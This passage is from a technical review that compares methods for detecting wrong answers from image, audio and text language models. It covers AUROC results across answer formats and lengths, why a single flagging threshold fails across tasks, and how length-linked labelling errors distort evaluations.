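With 218 questions, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03 for a single model. Averaging over 12 models removes only some of this noise, because all of them answered the same questions. The drop in AUROC for maximum entropy is much larger than this error, but the 0.01 rise for semantic entropy is too small to distinguish from noise.

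### The same questions with and without options

A second paired test used ScienceQA and MMMU, two multiple-choice exams with pictures. Seifi and colleagues removed the options and asked for short answers instead. Average accuracy fell from 65.3% to 36.4%, but AUROC changed little.

| Score | AUROC with options | AUROC without options |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 1 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
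| Semantic entropy | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| P(True) | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Abstention | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The same three scores lead in both columns, but in reverse order. Semantic methods gain the most, probably because they group answers by meaning, and free answers vary in meaning while sampled option letters often agree. Although AUROC was stable, the system was less useful without options. At a 20% error rate, maximum entropy allowed it to answer 55% of the questions with options and 23% without, because far fewer of its free answers were correct.

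*Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (Grace and Wang, 2026) reports a similar comparison on four models that answer questions about recordings. The table averages the results over the models. First-token entropy is the same measure with or without answer options. Semantic entropy counts option letters when there are options and clusters answers by two-way entailment when there are none.

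| Benchmark | Accuracy, with → without options | AUROC, first-token entropy | AUROC, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQUA-Bench | 49.9% → 59.4% | 0.646 → 0.707 | 0.636 → 0.727 |
| MMAR | 53.9% → 28.2% | 0.700 → 0.654 | 0.679 → 0.706 |
| MMAU | 69.6% → 29.3% | 0.821 → 0.694 | 0.786 → 0.674 |
| MMSU | 57.1% → 29.5% | 0.785 → 0.659 | 0.753 → 0.680 |

Accuracy fell by half or nearly half on the three ordinary benchmarks. AQUA-Bench was the exception because it includes questions that the recording can't answer. Grace and Wang think it was easier for models to say in their own words that a question was unanswerable than to choose that option.

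Across all four benchmarks, first-token entropy averaged 0.738 with options and 0.679 without, while semantic entropy averaged 0.714 and 0.697. First-token entropy, which uses a single token, therefore did better than semantic entropy, which uses ten samples, only when options were given. Without options, taking the maximum entropy over the whole reply instead of the first token raised the average to 0.694, about level with semantic entropy, but this recovered only about a quarter of the drop from 0.738.

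The audio comparison isn't perfectly matched. A question like "Which of these sounds comes first?" makes no sense without its options, so Grace and Wang dropped 78 of 1,000 questions from MMAU, 23 of 995 from MMAR and 1,181 of 5,000 from MMSU. They also added a hint about abstaining to part of AQUA-Bench. Removing options makes errors easier to detect in one of the two studies and harder in the other. In both, a token score is at least as good as ten samples when the options are visible, and sampling catches up when they aren't.

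In the audio study, Grace and Wang also deleted the question and left the recording and the options. Accuracy fell only from 57.7% to 54.2%, and the AUROC of token confidence fell by only 0.010. Deleting the recording instead lowered accuracy by 17.8 points and AUROC by 0.108. If the options are "a dog barking" and "a car horn", a model can pick the sound it heard without knowing the question. A high multiple-choice AUROC may therefore reflect how well the confidence score detects a poor match between the recording and the options, which is easier than detecting a wrong answer to a question.

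### Results over six sets of questions

The wider comparison by Seifi and colleagues uses more data but gives up control over the questions. Its short answers come from ScienceQA, MMMU and the concise version of MM-Vet, its sentence-length answers from 200 FSVQA questions, and its long answers from the detailed version of MM-Vet and the 60 questions of LLaVA-Bench. Compute is measured as the number of runs of the model being tested, including the run that writes the answer.

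| Score | Cost | Short | Sentence | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Mean token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| P(True) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
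| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The long column shows the same pattern as the paired test. The sentence column is weaker evidence because it comes from a single set of 200 questions. P(True) does best there, and Seifi and colleagues propose that a single true-or-false verdict suits a sentence that states one fact.

Temperature matters as much as the choice of method. The models wrote their graded answers at temperature 0.1, where maximum entropy scored only 0.62 on short answers because the sharpened distribution leaves almost no entropy. A second run at temperature 1, used only to measure entropy, raised the score to 0.75. Seifi and colleagues point out that rescaling the first run can't replace the second, since a different token at any step changes every distribution after it. But the first position has the same context in both runs, so for a one-letter answer, recording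 the logits before applying the temperature should give nearly all of this benefit without a second run. Seifi and colleagues also leave unlikely tokens out of their entropies. They count a token with a probability of 0.9 or more as certain, so it adds nothing, which removes some of the noise that a full-vocabulary entropy would contain.

The average number of semantic clusters among ten samples helps explain the semantic scores. It was 1.4 on ScienceQA and 2.3 on MMMU, where for many questions all ten samples chose the same letter, giving an entropy of zero. It was 5.6 for concise MM-Vet answers and 5.5 for detailed ones, so the number of clusters depends more on whether answers are free-form than on their length. When most questions produce five or six clusters, counting clusters no longer separates them well. On the concise MM-Vet answers, kernel language entropy, which accounts for partial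 similarity between answers, scored 0.81, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy.

Model size changed the ranking too. Averaged over all the sets, P(True) rose from 0.66 for the 2-billion-parameter models to 0.71 at 7 to 8 billion and 0.75 at 26 to 72 billion, while kernel language entropy stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. On long answers from the largest models, P(True) scored 0.76 against 0.72 for kernel language entropy and needed about a fifth as many runs. Seifi and colleagues left a matched comparison with text-only models for future work, so these figures do not measure how ordinary chat models behave.

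### Choosing a score by the length of the answer

If the best score depends on length, a system can choose which score to use by counting the words in its reply. Seifi and colleagues used maximum entropy at temperature 1 for replies of up to five words and P(True) for longer ones. This matched kernel language entropy's average AUROC of 0.74 with two runs instead of eleven. They then added a third run with the abstention prompt and ranked every question on which the model abstained above all the others. The average rose to 0.79, with most of the gain on short answers (0.76 to 0.81) and sentences (0.72 to 0.79).

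Abstention is a poor score by itself, with an average AUROC of 0.60, because it is binary. It helps here because it flags wrong answers that the other scores rank as safe.

Unlike the separate scores, the combination had the advantage of being fitted on labelled questions. Entropy and P(True) are on different scales, so the method has to convert both into a probability of error before it can rank a five-word reply against a six-word one. It learned this conversion from up to 60 questions per benchmark, and LLaVA-Bench has only 60. The test set also included these questions. The effect is probably small because there are so few parameters to fit, but the figure of 0.79 still needs a test on benchmarks not used for fitting.

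The coverage results are less encouraging. Suppose a model answers a share $a$ of questions correctly and the system may have an error rate of at most $r$ among its replies. A perfect score would let it give all the right answers plus as many wrong ones as the limit allows, so the largest possible share of questions answered is

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{a}{1-r}$$

or 1 if that is smaller. For the long answers, $a$ was 0.556, so with $r=0.2$ a perfect score would allow 70% of questions. The best real one, P(True), allowed 36%, and choosing by length did not improve on it. For sentences the two figures were 86% and 65%. Coverage also depended more on the model than on the score. Between the weakest and strongest models it ranged from 0.20 to 0.61, while AUROC differed by only 0.08.

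### Text-only models

In the available text-only comparisons, the questions differ along with the format. Kang and colleagues ran 16 methods on trivia (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and biographies. Each cell below gives the AUROC for Llama 3 8B first, then for GPT-4o-mini.

| Score | TriviaQA | GSM8K | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 / 0.813 | 0.699 / 0.735 | 0.682 / 0.681 |
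| Kernel language entropy | 0.792 / 0.820 | 0.662 / 0.706 | 0.680 / 0.678 |
| SAR | 0.804 / 0.835 | 0.768 / 0.764 | 0.674 / 0.671 |
| MARS | 0.763 / 0.792 | 0.730 / 0.735 | 0.660 / 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 0.759 / 0.836 | 0.579 / 0.652 | 0.698 / 0.717 |
| LARS | 0.861 / 0.852 | 0.834 / 0.840 | 0.677 / 0.640 |

LARS is a separate model, trained on labelled answers, that takes the question, the answer and the token probabilities and returns a reliability score. It did very well on trivia and mathematics but was no longer ahead of the other methods on biographies. The methods' scores all differed less on long text. For Llama 3 8B, AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.83 on mathematics but only from 0.64 to 0.70 on biographies.

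As in the image tests, scores based on token probabilities work well on short answers. SAR, which weights tokens by relevance and also compares samples, slightly outperformed semantic entropy on trivia for both models. But the table has no row for plain token entropy, so it can't show whether that score's performance drops sharply on biographies, as it did on detailed answers about images. The biographies also contain many claims, and Kang and colleagues say that scoring such text claim by claim still works less well than scoring short answers.

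In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested 24 methods that need only the text a model returns. They used two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, with 500 questions from each of four datasets. No method did best in every setting. Methods that did well on the open questions of TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA included asking the model to spread its confidence over several candidate answers and averaging its stated confidence over several samples. On multiple-choice questions, methods that compare the listed options had a clearer advantage.

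However, the multiple-choice questions all came from TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions, so we can't tell from this design whether the answer options or the misconceptions changed the ranking. The prompts also changed the answers. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B was right 48.5% of the time when asked to reason and then state one confidence, and 52.1% when asked to spread its confidence over candidates. That difference could be chance with 500 questions, but each method was still applied to a slightly different set of errors.

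### Why one threshold does not transfer

AUROC compares answers with one another, so it doesn't show where to set the threshold between accepting and flagging. A few labelled examples can be enough to set it for a single task, but setting it is harder for a system that receives several kinds of request.

Take two tasks with 100 answers each, half of them wrong. A score gives 0.1 to right answers and 0.2 to wrong ones on the first task, and 0.7 and 0.8 on the second. Within each task the ranking is perfect and AUROC is 1. After pooling, a wrong answer and a right answer can come from the two tasks in four equally common combinations:

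| Wrong answer from | Right answer from | Scores | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task | First task | 0.2 and 0.1 | Yes |
| First task | Second task | 0.2 and 0.7 | No |
| Second task | First task | 0.8 and 0.1 | Yes |
| Second task | Second task | 0.8 and 0.7 | Yes |

The pooled AUROC is 0.75, and no single threshold gives more than 75% correct decisions. A threshold of 0.15 classifies every answer to the first task correctly but flags every answer to the second. Raising it to 0.75 fixes the second task but leaves every error in the first unflagged.

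Pooling can also make a score look better than it is, as it did with reasoning chains for an easy and a hard question. If the harder task has higher uncertainty scores, the pooled AUROC rises even when the score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either task. Averaging the AUROC of separate benchmarks, as Seifi and colleagues and Grace and Wang do, avoids both effects, but the average doesn't describe how the score performs in a system that receives a mixture of requests.

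Seifi and colleagues measured this separately. For each model and method, they fitted one threshold on the pooled calibration questions and applied it everywhere, counting a decision as correct if it flagged a wrong answer or passed a right one. The results look poor compared with simply passing every answer, which would be correct on 84.9% of ScienceQA questions because the models answered that share correctly. Maximum entropy was correct on 85.7% and P(True) on 64.3%, even though P(True) had a respectable AUROC of 0.77 there.

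On MMMU, accuracy was 45.8%, so flagging every answer as wrong would be correct 54.2% of the time. P(True) and semantic entropy both had an AUROC of 0.68, but the P(True) threshold gave 66.6% correct decisions, while semantic entropy and closely related measures gave between 47.5% and 50.7%, worse than flagging every answer.

Converting the scores to probabilities didn't solve the problem. Seifi and colleagues fitted a map from score to error rate on the pooled questions, but every method still had an expected calibration error of 0.11 to 0.13, about the same as predicting one error rate for every answer. The map fits the pool as a whole but may not fit any single type of question in it.

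### How the question alone shifts a score

One reason for these shifts is that questions allow different numbers of answers. Chun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *COMET*, separate this from doubt about the input. They start with $K$ candidate answers to a question and ask a model how likely each candidate $y$ is to be a valid answer for the particular image. If that probability is $m_y$, and all the candidates are equally common before anyone looks at the image, their uncertainty is

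$$u=\underbrace{\ln K}_{\text{context}}+\underbrace{2\ln\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_y m_y\Big)-\ln\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_y m_y^2\Big)}_{\text{multiplicity}}=\ln\frac{\big(\sum_y m_y\big)^2}{\sum_y m_y^2}$$

The context term depends only on the question. "Is that a calico cat?" has two candidate answers, and "What letter of the alphabet is on the bottle?" has 26, so their context terms are 0.69 and 3.26 nats. The multiplicity term, which is zero or negative, measures how far the image narrows the choice. If $k$ candidates fit perfectly and the others not at all, the total is $\ln k$, however many candidates the question has.

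The cancellation fails when the model always gives wrong candidates a nonzero probability. Suppose it gives 0.9 to the right answer and 0.05 to every other candidate because of a general tendency rather than uncertainty about the picture.

| Question | Context | Multiplicity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two candidates | 0.69 | −0.59 | 0.11 |
| 26 candidates | 3.26 | −1.59 | 1.67 |

The image is the same, but a threshold of 1 nat accepts one answer and flags the other. Small amounts of probability on many wrong tokens affect ordinary entropy in the same way.

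Chun and colleagues trained a small module to predict both terms without generating an answer. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the average AUROC was 0.798 for the two terms together, 0.780 for multiplicity alone and 0.686 for context alone. The last figure is striking, since the context term is meant to depend on the question and not on the image. Some of a detector's success can come from recognising what sort of question it has been asked. (The trained module does receive the image as well, so it may have learned more than the definition implies.)

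The module transferred badly. For Qwen3-VL-2B, its average AUROC was 0.592 before adaptation, 0.685 after adaptation on more data from its own training source, and 0.798 after adaptation on questions from MMMU and VQA v2, two of the test benchmarks. Its lead over methods that need no training appears mostly after adaptation.

### Faulty labels and the length of answers

Every figure above also depends on someone deciding which answers are wrong. The older way is to count the words that an answer shares with the reference. Kang and colleagues note that such measures often miss answers that mean the same thing. They can also confuse length with error. The F1 rule that Farquhar and colleagues used for short phrases, with its threshold of 0.5, is an example. F1 balances the share of the answer's words found in the reference against the share of the reference's words found in the answer. If the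 reference is "Paris" and a correct answer has $n$ words including "Paris", then

$$F_1=\frac{2}{n+1}$$

"Paris" scores 1, "It's Paris" scores 0.67, and "The capital is Paris" scores 0.40, which counts as wrong. This scoring does little harm when the prompt produces short phrases, but it would mark many correct answers wrong if they were written as full sentences.

Errors in the correctness measure distort the evaluation more when the measure and the uncertainty score both depend on answer length. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly, 50 with one word and 50 with a six-word sentence, and gives each word a probability of 0.9. The negated log-probability is 0.11 nats for the one-word answers and 0.63 for the sentences. Word overlap with one-word references marks all the sentences wrong. Negated log-probability and word count then both have an AUROC of 1 for predicting which answers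 are marked wrong, even though every answer is correct.

Length normalisation removes the effect in this example because it gives every answer the same score. In real text it may overcorrect, since easy words pull down a sentence's average. The labels would then make a normalised score look worse than it is. In the audio results, the better measure varied by benchmark. Without answer options, the summed negative log-probability did better than perplexity, its length-normalised counterpart, on AQUA-Bench (0.736 to 0.724) and MMAR (0.680 to 0.646), but worse on MMAU (0.608 to 0.673) and MMSU (0.621 to 0.678). On AQUA-Bench a short refusal is often the right answer, which may have helped the summed score.

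Chun and colleagues used summed or averaged likelihood as a baseline. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC of the negative log-likelihood was 0.191, 0.247, 0.301 and 0.357 for their four models. Values this far below 0.5 mean that the score separates right answers from wrong ones but ranks them in the reverse order. Longer replies to questions the model got right could cause this, as could a reversed sign in the calculation. In either case, these results don't show that likelihood is useless on multiple choice.

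Most of the recent studies use a language model as the judge, which handles rewording better but has other faults. The judge in the audio study, Qwen3-4B, accepts a reply that conveys at least as much information as the reference, so a longer reply has more chances to pass. Seifi and colleagues warn that their labels for long answers don't distinguish invented content from omissions or excessive caution, and that a single wrong claim may cause a whole reply to be marked wrong.

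Random mistakes by a judge are less of a worry than mistakes tied to length. If a share $\alpha$ of the answers labelled wrong are really right, a share $\beta$ of those labelled right are really wrong, and the mistakes have nothing to do with the score, then

$$\text{observed AUROC}=0.5+(1-\alpha-\beta)(\text{true AUROC}-0.5)$$

With 10% of each group mislabelled, a true value of 0.80 becomes 0.74. The same formula applies to every score in the test, so the gaps between them shrink but their order stays the same. The formula no longer holds for all scores if labelling errors depend on length, because such errors help scores that rise with length and hurt those that fall.

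Two simple checks would catch much of the confounding from answer length. One is to include word count as a baseline detector, since there is very little evidence that a score is useful if it can't beat word count. The other is to compute AUROC within groups of answers of similar length. Human graders should also mark a sample of long and short answers separately, because an automated judge that is 90% accurate overall may be much less accurate on one of the two groups.

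### Which rankings hold up

These objections apply least to the drop in maximum token entropy's performance on long answers. The drop appeared on identical questions with nearly equal accuracy. Bad labels would have lowered the scores of other signals too, but on the same detailed replies with the same labels, kernel language entropy scored 0.75 and P(True) 0.73. The drop could still come from taking the maximum over the whole text, since Obeso and colleagues got 0.65 to 0.74 from token entropy when they took the maximum only within each name or date.

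The finding that token scores and sampling perform almost equally well on short answers is also fairly secure. It holds for questions about images and recordings, with or without answer options, and Gabriel and Wang found the same for short answers in text. The result depends on measuring entropy at a sensible temperature and looking at the right tokens. When the options are visible, token scores also require much less computation.

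Kernel language entropy's lead over semantic entropy is less secure. It averaged 0.03 for short answers about images, but Kang and colleagues found semantic entropy slightly ahead in five of six comparisons. The choice of clustering method, similarity measure or entailment model can produce a gap of that size, and the image study used only one entailment model for all its semantic methods.

The ranking of self-assessment against other signals varies between studies. Seifi and colleagues found stated confidence among the weakest scores, partly because 80.7% of the replies they could read gave the maximum confidence. Kang and colleagues found it the best of all the methods they tested on biographies. P(True) improved with model size in the image models, but its two versions in the audio study stayed weak, averaging about 0.55 or less on questions without answer options. Chun and colleagues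 used a similar question about correctness and got 0.511 on multiple choice with a 2-billion-parameter model and 0.733 with an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. Developers who want to use self-assessment therefore need to test it on their particular model and the kind of answer that model will give.
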